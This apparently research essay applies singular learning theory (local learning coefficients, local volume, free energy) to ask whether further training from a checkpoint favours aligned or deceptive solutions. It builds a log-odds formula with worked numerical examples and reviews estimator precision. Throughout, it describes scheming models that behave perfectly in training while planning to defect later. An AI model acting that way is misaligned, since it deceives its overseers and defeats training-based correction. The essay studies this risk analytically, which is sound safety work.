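The next two terms come from the volume law. The factor e^(−nε) sharply reduces the density of weights whose average loss is ε above the best, once ε is well above 1/n. What remains is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n.

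The constant contains everything that stops growing with n, including the steepness of the region's sides and the share of the prior that lies in the region. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) also writes out a random part, which depends on which examples are in the sample.

The derivation assumes independent examples and some technical conditions on the loss. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable one of these assumptions is for real data. The formula also describes a Bayesian learner. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as a central open question whether the same geometry predicts where gradient descent ends up.

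Even for a Bayesian learner, the formula is exact only as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested it on a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network's solutions arrange the features as the corners of regular polygons. The pentagon has an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss but constrains three more weights, which raises its LLC to 8.5. The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling from the posterior put the switch between 600 and 700. That is good agreement for an asymptotic formula, though Chen and colleagues caution that the constants can matter when n is low.

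### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose measure the size itself, starting from a trained network they call the anchor. They define a region made up of the points passed when moving from the anchor in a straight line, in every direction, until a cost function reaches a chosen cutoff. This is the largest star-shaped region around the anchor in which the cost function stays below the cutoff. "Star-shaped" means that the straight line from the anchor to any point in the region lies entirely inside it. The local volume is the size of this region under the reference measure.

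This definition leaves out low-loss weights if the loss rises above the cutoff on the straight line to them. With the loss w₁²w₂², the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss, and a zero-loss path along the axes connects them. The straight line between them passes through (½, ½), where the loss is 1/16, so with a cutoff of 0.01 neither point belongs to the other's neighbourhood.

The neighbourhood can be defined by the loss on a dataset or by the average KL divergence from the anchor, which measures in nats how far a network's output probabilities differ from the anchor's. A neighbourhood defined by loss may contain networks that do as well as the anchor but behave differently, whereas one defined by KL divergence contains only networks that behave like the anchor, at least on the inputs used to compute the divergence.

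The choice of inputs can change even the exponent. In the toy case with output w₁x + w₂x², if we compare outputs only at input 1, the neighbourhood contains the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 1, which includes solutions of both classes. If we also compare outputs at input 2, the neighbourhood becomes a small ellipse around the anchor, and the exponent rises from 1/2 to 1.

Scherlis and Belrose usually take the Gaussian used to initialise the network as their reference measure, because the ordinary volume is often infinite. In their digit classifier, for instance, some pixels are never used in the validation images, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value.

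If we plot log V(ε) against log ε, the local volume is the height of the curve at the chosen tolerance, and the LLC is its slope in the limit as ε goes to zero. The losses w² and 100w² give parallel lines, with the same LLC but different volumes at every tolerance.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC, which keeps only the slope, unchanged, although it can change the volume. The choice of reference measure doesn't affect the LLC either, provided that its density is smooth and positive around the solution. The LLC therefore avoids much of the problem in Bertrand's paradox, where the answer depended on how one chose a random chord.

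But this is also a serious limitation for an argument about a particular checkpoint, because a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint gives the same LLC as one centred anywhere else. The earlier solutions (0.6, 0.4) and (3.6, −2.6) both have an LLC of 1/2, although the Gaussian around the checkpoint gave a patch near the first about 8,100 times more probability than a patch near the second. In the free energy formula, that difference is entirely in the constant.

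The constant can be huge. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the initialisation Gaussian has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained network. When they varied the cutoff, the volume roughly followed the regular law, ε^(d/2). If that law holds up to a cutoff of 1 nat, tightening the cutoff from 1 to 0.01 accounts for only about 31 million of those 360 million orders of magnitude. The other 329 million are already present at 1 nat, so they belong to the constant.

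An exponent of d/2 is also surprising, since it is the upper limit for the LLC and measured LLCs of neural networks fall below it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this is because they use KL divergence or because they use a Gaussian, which smoothly cuts off the flat directions. Their method may also contribute, because a random direction contains a little of every steep direction, so the cost function can rise quadratically along it even if many other directions are flat. If d/2 is right for these neighbourhoods, the exponent is the same for every network of a given architecture, and any difference in size between two solutions' neighbourhoods comes from the constant.

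### Does the exponent outweigh the constant?

In the comments under a forum post on Scherlis and Belrose's paper, one person asked why singular learning theory, the field Watanabe founded, discards the overall scale of V(ε). Another replied that scale hardly matters in the limit, because a three-dimensional ball of low-loss solutions always takes up more of the prior than a two-dimensional disc, whatever their sizes. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the advantage of the extra dimension is finite in practice, but a difference in scale would have to be extremely large to overcome it. A commenter on *Hessian and basin volume* reasoned the same way and concluded that we need to compare volumes only between basins with the same number of dimensions.

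Scherlis disagreed. The constant is negligible with infinite data, but with finite data the exponent's advantage is only a factor of log n, which a large constant could outweigh. Here n is the number of training examples, and log n is about 14 for a million examples and 30 for ten trillion. Scherlis also doubted that anyone can count the dimensions cleanly, because the steepness of the loss in different directions falls off gradually, with no clear gap between flat directions and steep ones. A 301-dimensional sphere need not be "bigger" in any useful sense than a 300-dimensional one with a much larger radius.

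For example, suppose a network has two box-shaped low-loss regions, one with 301 free directions and the other with 300. Every constrained direction is 1/√n wide, where n is the number of training examples, and the first box is one unit wide in each free direction. If the second box's free directions are also one unit wide, the extra free direction makes the first box √n times larger, or 1,000 times larger for a million examples. But the second box is larger if its free directions are 2.4% wider than the first's. If they are 10% wider, the first box is larger only when n exceeds about 7 × 10²⁴.

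The measured exponent can also converge slowly as the tolerance shrinks. For the loss w₁²w₂², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The slope of log V against log ε is 0.44 at a tolerance of one in a million and 0.47 at one in a trillion. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) describes the same logarithmically slow convergence in a toy model with multiplicity 2, where the value measured before convergence also depends on the width of the Gaussian used to stay near the solution.

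*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* describes a more extreme case, in which a network with 256 weights learns to output zero for every input. Its possible errors break down into a series of patterns, each typically much fainter than the one before. With n examples, only patterns stronger than about 1/n are detectable, so weight changes that produce only fainter patterns are effectively unconstrained by the data. The measured exponent is therefore small at realistic data sizes, and it rises roughly as the square of log n. The post argues that the exponent would reach its limit only with data roughly exponential in the size of the model. Readers objected in the comments that the true limit is much lower than the 64 given in the post. The writer accepted the correction and agreed that linear networks have much lower limits, but maintained that the main point stands.

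Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, makes a similar concession. He says the theory alone could not establish that the predicted jumps between solutions would happen even in toy models, because nobody knows all the lower-order terms. It took experiments like the one with the polygons to show that they do. Dimension always outweighs the lower-order terms in the limit of infinite data, but Scherlis is right that this does not settle what happens at the data sizes people use.

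Leaving out the constant matters much more when comparing two solutions than when describing one. Suppose a solution has an average loss of 1 nat on a million examples, an LLC of 1,000 and a constant of 50. Its free energy is about 1,013,866 nats, and leaving out the constant changes that by 0.005%. Suppose a second solution has the same loss, an LLC of 1,001 and a constant of 20. When the two are compared, the loss terms cancel, and so do nearly all of the LLC terms. The first solution is a million times more probable if only the LLC is counted, but including the constants makes the second about ten million times more probable.

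Standard statistical practice can hide this problem. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a model by its total loss plus (d/2)·log n. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that in regular cases this score differs from the free energy only by a random amount that does not grow with n. Omitting that amount is often harmless when statisticians compare models with different numbers of parameters on a lot of data. But two solutions of one network have the same d, so BIC gives them the same penalty, and they may differ only in the amount it omits.

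*Patterning* (2026) describes the LLC as determining which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours. This holds once n is large enough that the solutions differ more in λ·log n than in their constants. In the example with LLCs of 1,000 and 1,001, that takes about 10¹³ examples.

The comparison between aligned and deceptive solutions that fit the training data equally well is of this kind, and their distances from the checkpoint affect only the constants. Later training stages may also use far fewer examples than pretraining, which makes log n smaller. Even in the two-weight case, if the solution at (3.6, −2.6) had an LLC lower by 1, it would take about 8,100 examples for the lower LLC to offset the solution's greater distance from the checkpoint.

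## The rebuilt argument, term by term

Suppose a developer trains further from a checkpoint, and the run can end in one aligned region of low-loss weights, A, or in any of K deceptive regions of equal size, each called D. Take an idealised Bayesian learner whose prior is a Gaussian of variance σ² centred on the checkpoint. Its log odds for the aligned region against all the deceptive ones together are

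n(L_D − L_A) + (λ_D − λ_A)·ln n + (r_D² − r_A²)/(2σ²) + ln(c_A/c_D) − ln K.

A positive total favours A, and a negative total favours deception. The total is in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

This formula is an illustration, not a published result, but its first two terms have a precedent. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compare a simple but misaligned region with a complex but aligned one, using only the loss and λ. They assume that the lower-order terms cancel, which is unsafe for a run from a particular checkpoint because those terms include the distance from the checkpoint.

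### Where the terms come from

The free energy formula gives a region's posterior weight as roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ) · c · e^(−r²/2σ²). Dividing A's weight by K times D's weight and taking the logarithm gives the five terms.

The *loss term*, n(L_D − L_A), compares how well the two solutions fit the n training examples. It is positive if a schemer does slightly worse in training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith says a schemer might do worse because it uses some of its resources to decide whether to scheme and to check whether the moment to defect has come.

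The *simplicity term*, (λ_D − λ_A)·ln n, compares local learning coefficients. With a million examples, one unit of λ is worth 13.8 nats.

The *distance term* comes from the Gaussian, whose density falls off as e^(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the checkpoint to the nearest point of the region. This term produced the factor of 8,100 between the near and far solutions in the two-weight case.

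The *constant term*, ln(c_A/c_D), covers the remaining differences in volume, such as how steep the regions' sides are and how far the regions extend in directions the data don't constrain. Lau and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes use ln c as a complexity measure for regular models, where λ is the same for every solution.

The *number term*, −ln K, arises because the weights of separate regions add up, as in the derivation by Chen and colleagues. Assuming that the deceptive regions are equal in size gives their number the greatest possible influence. If one region were a million times larger than each of the others, it would take a million of the others to double the total.

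The formula omits the multiplicity m, which matters little here because a difference of one in m shifts the total by 2.6 nats at a million examples. The formula also omits solutions that are neither aligned nor deceptive. If there are several aligned regions, K should be the ratio of deceptive to aligned regions.

### A worked example

The numbers below are made up, with n = 1,000,000.

| Term | Assumption | Nats in favour of A |
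|---|---|---|
| Loss | D's loss is 0.0001 higher per example | +100 |
| Simplicity | D's λ is lower by 10 | −138 |
| Distance | D's squared distance is larger by 0.2, and σ² = 0.001 | +100 |
| Constants | equal | 0 |
| Number | K = 1,000,000 | −14 |
| Total | | +48 |

A total of +48 nats means odds of about 10²¹ to 1 in favour of the aligned region. If the loss gap is zero, the total is −52 nats, and the odds are about 4 × 10²² to 1 in favour of deception. Moderate changes to the inputs turn near-certain alignment into near-certain deception because the formula exponentiates its total.

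Even with the loss gap, deception becomes the more likely outcome if its advantage in λ is more than 13.5 units instead of 10, or if the gap in squared distance is less than about 0.1. The gap of 0.2 is small, since moving every weight in a trillion-weight model by less than half a millionth is enough to produce it. Real solutions could differ by far more than that, and the distance term would then dominate the total.

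The width of the Gaussian matters just as much. Raising σ² from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the distance term from 100 nats to 10 and changes the total to −42.

Setting the constants equal is not a neutral choice. Suppose the average loss rises as hw²/2 when a constrained weight moves a distance w from its best value. Under a Gaussian of variance σ², the penalty for constraining that weight is about ½·ln(nhσ²) nats. The simplicity term accounts for ½·ln n of this, so the constants have to account for the remaining ½·ln(hσ²). They are equal only if hσ² = 1, which for σ² = 0.001 means a steep curvature of h = 1,000.

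If h is 1 instead, and D's advantage of 10 units comes from 20 weights that A constrains and D leaves free, that advantage is worth 69 nats rather than 138. It shrinks because a narrow Gaussian already keeps every weight close to its checkpoint value, so a free direction adds less room. The total with no loss gap then goes from −52 to +17, and the aligned region becomes the more likely one.

### How much the number of goals matters

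An advantage of 10 units of λ multiplies a region's weight by n¹⁰, which is 10⁶⁰ for a million examples. With everything else equal, it would take 10⁶⁰ deceptive regions to offset a disadvantage of 10 units, and a million regions would offset only one unit. Even the ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (69 nats) that Carlsmith invented for the strict counting argument would offset only five units.

In the worked example with the loss gap, increasing K alone would make deception the favourite only if K rose from 10⁶ to about 7 × 10²⁶. Lowering D's λ by another 3.5 units would have the same effect. The number of possible schemer goals counts only through its logarithm, so a long list of them is weak evidence by itself.

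A great variety of goals can matter more if the goals lie in one connected region. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that a schemer's goal might "float around" during training. Once a model plays along with training, it gets the same reward whether its goal is paperclips or staples, so the reward doesn't stop SGD from changing one goal into the other. If the weights can move between the two goals without raising the loss, both goals are in the same region. The variety then appears as free directions, each of which typically lowers λ by one half.

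Twenty free directions are therefore enough for 10 units. If the constants are equal, each free direction makes the region about 1,000 times larger at a million examples, as it did for the box-shaped regions in the previous section, so 20 of them make it about 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ times larger. Variety that would take an absurd 10⁶⁰ separate regions to represent can therefore come from only 20 free directions within one region. Anyone using the formula has to count this variety in either K or λ_D, but not in both.

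This drift in the model's goal might also remove its reason to scheme. In the standard story, a model plays along so that training will leave its goal intact. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip maximiser would not play along if it knew training would turn it into a staple maximiser anyway. Its training performance would suffer, and the region would no longer have low loss. Free directions help the deceptive side only if the model doesn't foresee the drift, doesn't mind it, or has some other reason to play along.

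### The critical sample size

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the simplicity term grows only as ln n. If D is simpler but fits slightly worse, a small dataset favours D and a large one favours A. Write δλ for λ_A − λ_D and δL for L_D − L_A. Ignoring the other terms, the two sides balance when n·δL = δλ·ln n, so the critical sample size n* satisfies

n*/ln n* = δλ/δL.

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 10/0.0001 = 100,000, so n* is about 1.4 million. A loss gap ten times smaller raises n* to about 17 million, and a gap a hundred times smaller raises it to about 190 million.

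Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive the same threshold for supervised learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends it to reinforcement learning, where n is the number of attempts at the task and regret replaces loss. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best achievable expected return. The paper's main theorem assumes that no attempt, however lucky, can earn more than the best average return from its starting point.

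They conclude that, on the Bayesian picture, an imperfect policy may be a different and simpler policy that remains favoured until n is large enough, rather than an unfinished version of the optimal one, as people often assume. Safety guarantees that assume the agent is close enough to optimal would then fail, even though nothing had gone wrong with the optimisation.

Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay such a switch or eliminate it. In the worked example with all terms of the formula included, the aligned region is favoured below about 5,900 examples because it is closer to the checkpoint. Deception is favoured from there to about 437,000 examples, and the aligned region is favoured again after that. If σ² is below 0.00084 instead of 0.001, deception is never favoured. The switch at 5,900 is less reliable than the one at 437,000 because the free energy formula is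 an approximation for large n.

If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the loss term is zero for every n, so the critical sample size is infinite and more data of the same kind only helps the simpler solution. If we remove the loss gap from the worked example, the aligned region is ahead by 17 nats at 1,000 examples and behind by 52 at a million. It falls another 23 nats behind with each further tenfold increase in data.

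Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that with enough data "we will *get what we asked* for", but they assume that the aligned solution has the lowest loss. A schemer that imitates the aligned solution perfectly during training has the same loss. A developer needs examples on which the schemer behaves worse to overturn its 52-nat advantage, but may not need many. If the schemer's loss is 5 nats higher on each such example, eleven in a million would be enough. The difficulty is finding situations in which a schemer would reveal itself during training.

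### The simplicity argument as a difference in λ

The local simplicity argument becomes the claim that some reachable deceptive solution has a lower λ than the aligned ones, by enough to outweigh the loss, distance and constant terms.

The deceptive solution may have a simpler goal, which constrains fewer directions, but it also needs machinery to recognise training, work out what behaviour earns reward and decide to behave that way. If the simpler goal removes *s* ordinary constrained directions and the machinery adds *t*, then λ_D − λ_A = (t − s)/2. In the worked example, *s* must exceed *t* by 20, but nobody knows either number for any model.

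Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters. The formula depends on that number, not on its share of the model's parameters, so the saving could matter even in a model with a trillion. Fifty fewer constrained directions would lower λ by 25, which makes a difference of 345 nats at a million examples. That figure is probably far too high, because he assumed one parameter per bit. With a million examples, it takes about ten bits to specify a constrained weight, so 50 bits correspond to five weights and 35 nats, which could still decide a close comparison.

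The representations of tests and lies that a model acquires in pretraining shorten the distance r_D, because later training has less of the machinery of deception to build, but they need not lower λ_D. If damaging certain weights would make a schemer stop pretending to be aligned, its training loss would rise, so the data constrain those weights in D no matter which stage of training produced them. The same weights may be unconstrained in A. This difference disappears only if ordinary tasks in the new training data also depend on those weights, since the data then constrain them in both solutions.

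Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give one reason to expect λ_D to be lower. Human values may involve many contingent rules and edge cases, and a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. Elliott and colleagues similarly suggest that, for agents trained in many environments, one policy of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task.

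These are good reasons to worry about shortcuts, but they apply less well to a schemer that behaves perfectly in training. To comply in every edge case that training covers, the schemer must represent the same rules as an aligned model. The only part it can leave out is the one that makes an aligned model care about those rules. The complexity of human values is therefore a clearer reason to expect solutions with slightly higher loss than to expect perfect schemers.

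Measured LLC differences between behaviours can be much larger than 10 units. Elliott and colleagues trained small networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and could otherwise be anywhere. The agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, taking the cheese on the way if they could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the mean estimated LLCs of these three policies were 28, 126 and 329.

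The difference of about 200 between the last two policies would amount to 2,800 nats at a million examples. But the corner-seeking policy also gets less reward, so the two solutions don't perform equally well. The estimates for the cheese-seeking policy had a standard deviation of 85, and they fell gradually late in training while its behaviour stayed practically the same. A behaviour therefore doesn't have a single λ. An estimate of λ_D − λ_A depends on which weights represent each behaviour, and that choice could easily shift it by more than 10 units.

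### Simplicity as description length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects λ to description length, another measure of simplicity, which gives a reason to call a solution with low λ "simple". It uses a two-part code, in which a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model. The code gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more of the weight space. With the precision set by n, the total message is longer than under a code based on the true distribution by λ·log n, up to smaller terms.

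*Simple versus short* argues that the Bayesian preference for simplicity is more than a preference for short descriptions. This is compatible with the two-part code's account of simplicity if "short" in the paper means a short program or few parameters, because the two-part code measures length by the precision the weights need.

Carlsmith criticizes a similar result, the Levin bound, according to which random weights are more likely to produce simple functions. In the version he had seen, the code is built from the distribution over weights, so probable functions get short descriptions whatever the distribution is. The same criticism applies to the two-part code, which shows that volume can serve as a description length but not that large regions are simple in any independent sense.

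*Compressibility Measures Complexity* is less open to that criticism. It rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer allowed values, until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a long stretch of training, the number of values needed grew linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98), so the LLC does track a practical measure of compressibility. But the paper compared successive checkpoints of a model, whose losses and LLCs both changed a great deal, so it doesn't show that the LLC can rank two solutions with equal loss.

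*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs. It derives an error bound for Bayesian learning with neural networks, similar to the bound for Solomonoff induction, an ideal Bayesian learner that considers all programs. For any reference network and any sequence of inputs, the learner's total expected error is at most the reference network's error plus its description length, with a small allowance for tolerance. The description length is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of networks whose outputs match the reference network's on every input, within the tolerance.

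The derivation uses a uniform prior, but Bushnaq notes that it also works for others, such as Gaussians. We can therefore centre the prior on a checkpoint. The description length is then the number of bits needed to specify a solution to someone who already has the checkpoint, and it depends on distance and the constants as well as λ. This seems a better meaning for "simple, given what the checkpoint already contains". In the worked example, D is about 199 bits simpler than A if only λ counts, but 55 bits simpler when distance is included.

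Bushnaq's description length requires a match on all inputs, while the volume in the log odds requires only a small average error on training data. A description of one particular schemer would therefore have to cover what it does after training, including which goal it pursues. Bushnaq guesses that the description length tends to be smaller than the corresponding quantity for training data alone. This looks like a slip, since fewer settings of the weights meet a stricter condition, which makes the description longer.

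Unlike standard singular learning theory, the bound doesn't require the inputs to keep coming from the same distribution, so it covers the change from training to deployment. But it limits only the total error of a learner that sees the right answer after each prediction, and all of that error could fall on the first inputs after deployment. A learner with log odds of 52 nats (75 bits) in favour of deception needs that much contrary evidence to reach even odds, and a deployed model whose weights no longer change can't learn from such evidence.

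This work also bears on Hubinger's calculation, which was over programs rather than network weights. In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, Bushnaq hoped to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computing resources. A commenter on the sketch doubted that program length would remain central once the hypotheses form a continuum of weights rather than a countable list.

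*From SLT to AIT* makes a more cautious claim. Bushnaq now thinks that a learner using programs can probably match one using networks, up to the length of the description of the network architecture. The converse, that a learner using networks can match one using programs, is probably false for arbitrary architectures, and Bushnaq could not prove it even for transformers that write out their reasoning. Bushnaq's attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1, because it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the computation.

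Even a proof of the conjectures might not support Hubinger's numbers. In his example, deceptive programs had the advantage because *l* was 10 bits shorter than *a*. A bound that holds only up to the number of bits needed to simulate a computer inside a neural network can't preserve that difference if the number is much larger than 10. The conjectures also concern how well each learner predicts, so they don't distinguish between two solutions that fit the training data equally well.

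A short description doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution, either. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) presents a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

### What remains of the indifference objection

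The rebuilt argument avoids part of Belrose and Pope's objection to the principle of indifference. If we split each deceptive region in half, for example into "paperclips" and "paperclips made on a Tuesday", K doubles and c_D halves. The number term falls by ln 2 and the constant term rises by ln 2, so the total stays the same. Because the volumes of the halves add up to the volume of the original region, the total doesn't depend on how finely we distinguish goals.

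The choice of measure still matters, as it did for random chords. The worked example gave opposite answers for σ² = 0.001 and σ² = 0.01. But we can now argue that one choice is better than another, because the measure should match the scatter from a run's own randomness, and we can observe that scatter across repeated runs.

The rebuilt argument also replaces the principle of indifference with the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis could be false, but it is a claim about what optimisers do, so experiments can test it.

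Most of the other premises become empirically testable too. Given one aligned and one deceptive set of weights, researchers could compute each set's loss on the same data and its distance from the checkpoint. They could estimate λ from how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. They could also estimate the local volume under a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint, a single number that combines the simplicity, distance and constant terms. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of local volume as a network's information content.

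K is harder to estimate because nobody knows how to list the deceptive regions that a run could reach. But getting K wrong by a factor of a million changes the total by only 14 nats, the same as an error of one unit in λ_D − λ_A.

The larger obstacle is that all these measurements require a deceptive solution. If an ordinary run from the checkpoint has produced one, the developer already knows that such runs can produce schemers, and could estimate how often more directly by repeating the run. If researchers have trained a deceptive model on purpose, they can measure its λ, volume and distance, but the schemers that ordinary training would produce might be simpler, occupy more volume or lie closer to the checkpoint.

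## How these quantities are estimated and how precise they are

To compare an aligned and a deceptive set of weights trained from the same checkpoint, researchers would need measurements precise to within a few tens of nats, because a difference that small can determine which is more likely. They estimate these quantities by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss or the outputs change, because nobody can compute the exact local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large transformer, and drawing random weights until some land in a low-loss region is infeasible.

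### From a rise in loss to an LLC

The estimator of Lau and colleagues lets the weights move at random around a solution and records how much the loss rises on average. This average reveals the exponent because, by the volume law, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Let the random movement visit each point with probability proportional to e^(−nβε), where n is the number of examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the loss holds the weights back. The excess loss then has an average of λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

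λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the movement − loss at the solution).

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n because, at that temperature, the average total loss matches the leading terms of the free energy. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an LLC of 1,000 corresponds to an average rise in loss of only 0.014 nats per example.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise, moves the weights. The chain of steps starts at the solution w*. At each step, SGLD takes a random batch of examples and moves the weights downhill by s/2 times nβ times the slope of the loss, where s is the step size. It also pulls them back towards w* by s/2 times γ times their displacement from it, where γ sets the strength of the pull. Then it adds independent Gaussian noise of variance s to every weight. The loss is recorded at each step. Researchers discard the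 early part of the chain, when the loss is still climbing, and average the losses from the rest. In their tests on linear networks, Lau and colleagues kept only the last 10% of the steps.

### Step size, chain length and the spring

Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out fully in the time available and the estimate is too low. Too large a step causes numerical errors that push the estimate up, sometimes until the numbers overflow. A chain that is too short also gives too low an estimate, and even a slow upward drift in the recorded loss can mean a serious underestimate.

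The spring keeps the chain near the solution, but it also reduces how much directions with low curvature add to the estimate. If the loss rises as hw²/2 along some direction, that direction should add ½ to λ. With the spring it adds ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), which is close to ½ only when nβh is much larger than γ. For a million examples, β = 1/ln n and γ = 1, every direction with a curvature h well above 0.000014 adds almost the full ½. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when a chain has problems. They conjecture that the estimator recovers the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or worked out the conditions.

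Researchers use very different settings for large language models. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for Pythia-6.9B, with chains of 100 steps. By the formula above, a direction with curvature 30 then adds 0.25 to the estimate instead of 0.5, and one with curvature 1 adds 0.016. The LLC by definition does not depend on steepness, but an estimate made with these settings depends on it heavily. Each unit of the estimate also corresponds to a tenth of a nat of extra loss, although the LLC describes the limit as the extra loss goes to zero.

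Chen and Murfet describe the temperature as setting the estimate's resolution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimate hardly changes if one replaces the real data distribution with a simplified one that lacks its fainter statistical patterns. At the Pythia settings, one assumption requires the largest curvature to stay below 30. They found no measurements for large transformers, and a much smaller image network had a largest curvature of about 150. If the assumptions hold, whatever distinguishes schemers from aligned models on rare inputs could be too faint to affect the estimate.

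Even with perfect sampling, the choice of training examples can shift the estimate by roughly √(λ/(2 ln n)), which is 6 units for an LLC of 1,000 and a million examples. The worked example in the previous section depended on a difference of 10.

### Tests where the answer is known

A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different sets of matrices have the same product, so its weights are highly singular. Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient in 2024, and no other kind of large network has a known one.

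Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, each with between about a thousand and 100 million weights. Their estimates closely followed the formula across the whole range, including for solutions found by SGD. As the networks grew, they had to cut the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and lengthen the chains from 10,000 steps to 50,000, and some chains still diverged.

Estimates have been less accurate in some smaller tests. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) estimated LLCs for products of two matrices and got the right dependence on their rank, with coefficients about 13% too low. For polynomials fitted to 500 points, the estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, which is the correct value for a regular model. A likely cause is the combination of the estimator's spring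 term and the small dataset. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the estimator counts that coefficient as having almost no effect on the loss. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but that can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

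In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) turned the linear networks into a benchmark for samplers. They noticed that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among a network's best solutions, while Lau and colleagues had measured randomly chosen solutions, whose true LLC could be higher. The benchmark uses solutions whose LLC is known exactly, including both the network's most degenerate solutions (those with the lowest LLC) and more typical ones. The exact calculation for typical solutions is so demanding that the networks could have only about 10,000 weights.

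They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients, while SGHMC and SGNHT use momentum. At the most degenerate solutions, the two adaptive samplers did best in networks of 1 million and 10 million weights. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less from run to run and more often ranked networks in the right order. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights and less clear at 100,000. Plain SGLD could reach the right average, but only at step sizes where a significant share of its runs diverged.

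In the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both typical and highly degenerate solutions, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions, but its estimates were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers gave estimates that were systematically too high at typical solutions, and nobody has explained why.

These biases would not cancel in a comparison. Suppose the deceptive solution is more degenerate than the aligned one because its goal can drift freely. Plain SGLD would then underestimate the deceptive solution's LLC, and an adaptive sampler would overestimate the aligned solution's LLC. Either error would make the deceptive solution look simpler, relative to the aligned one, than it is.

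No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers works here. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than in proportion to distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two layers the gradient grows as the cube of distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that the basic form of Langevin sampling diverges under faster-than-linear growth. Watanabe's theorem about the estimator also assumes a bounded region, and a spring that pulls the sampler back toward the checkpoint does not create one. The local estimates are still far more accurate than the theory gives reason to expect, which Hitchcock and Hoogland list as an open problem.

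They also caution that linear networks don't show every form of degeneracy. When they tried the samplers on part of a small transformer, they could check the results only for consistency. RMSPropSGLD gave steady results and failed obviously when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a wrong number that looked plausible.

For larger language models, the main independent check on the estimates is their linear relationship with compressibility in Pythia. This supports the rise in the estimates during training, but the relationship would be just as linear if every estimate were half the true value. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* lists the likely gap between estimated and true values as a main limitation, along with sensitivity to the settings.

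### Measuring volume along random directions

The local-volume estimator of Scherlis and Belrose samples random directions from the anchor instead of running a long chain. Their region around the anchor is star-shaped, so its volume depends only on how far it extends in each direction. For each sampled direction, the estimator searches for the distance r at which the network's outputs differ from the anchor's by the chosen cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. It then averages r^d over the directions, where d is the number of weights, because the volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to r^d. The estimate is this average multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a Gaussian reference measure, an integral of the Gaussian's density along each direction replaces r^d.

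The estimate is exact when averaged over every possible direction, but it is almost certain to be far too small with any number of directions a researcher could sample, by millions of orders of magnitude for large networks.

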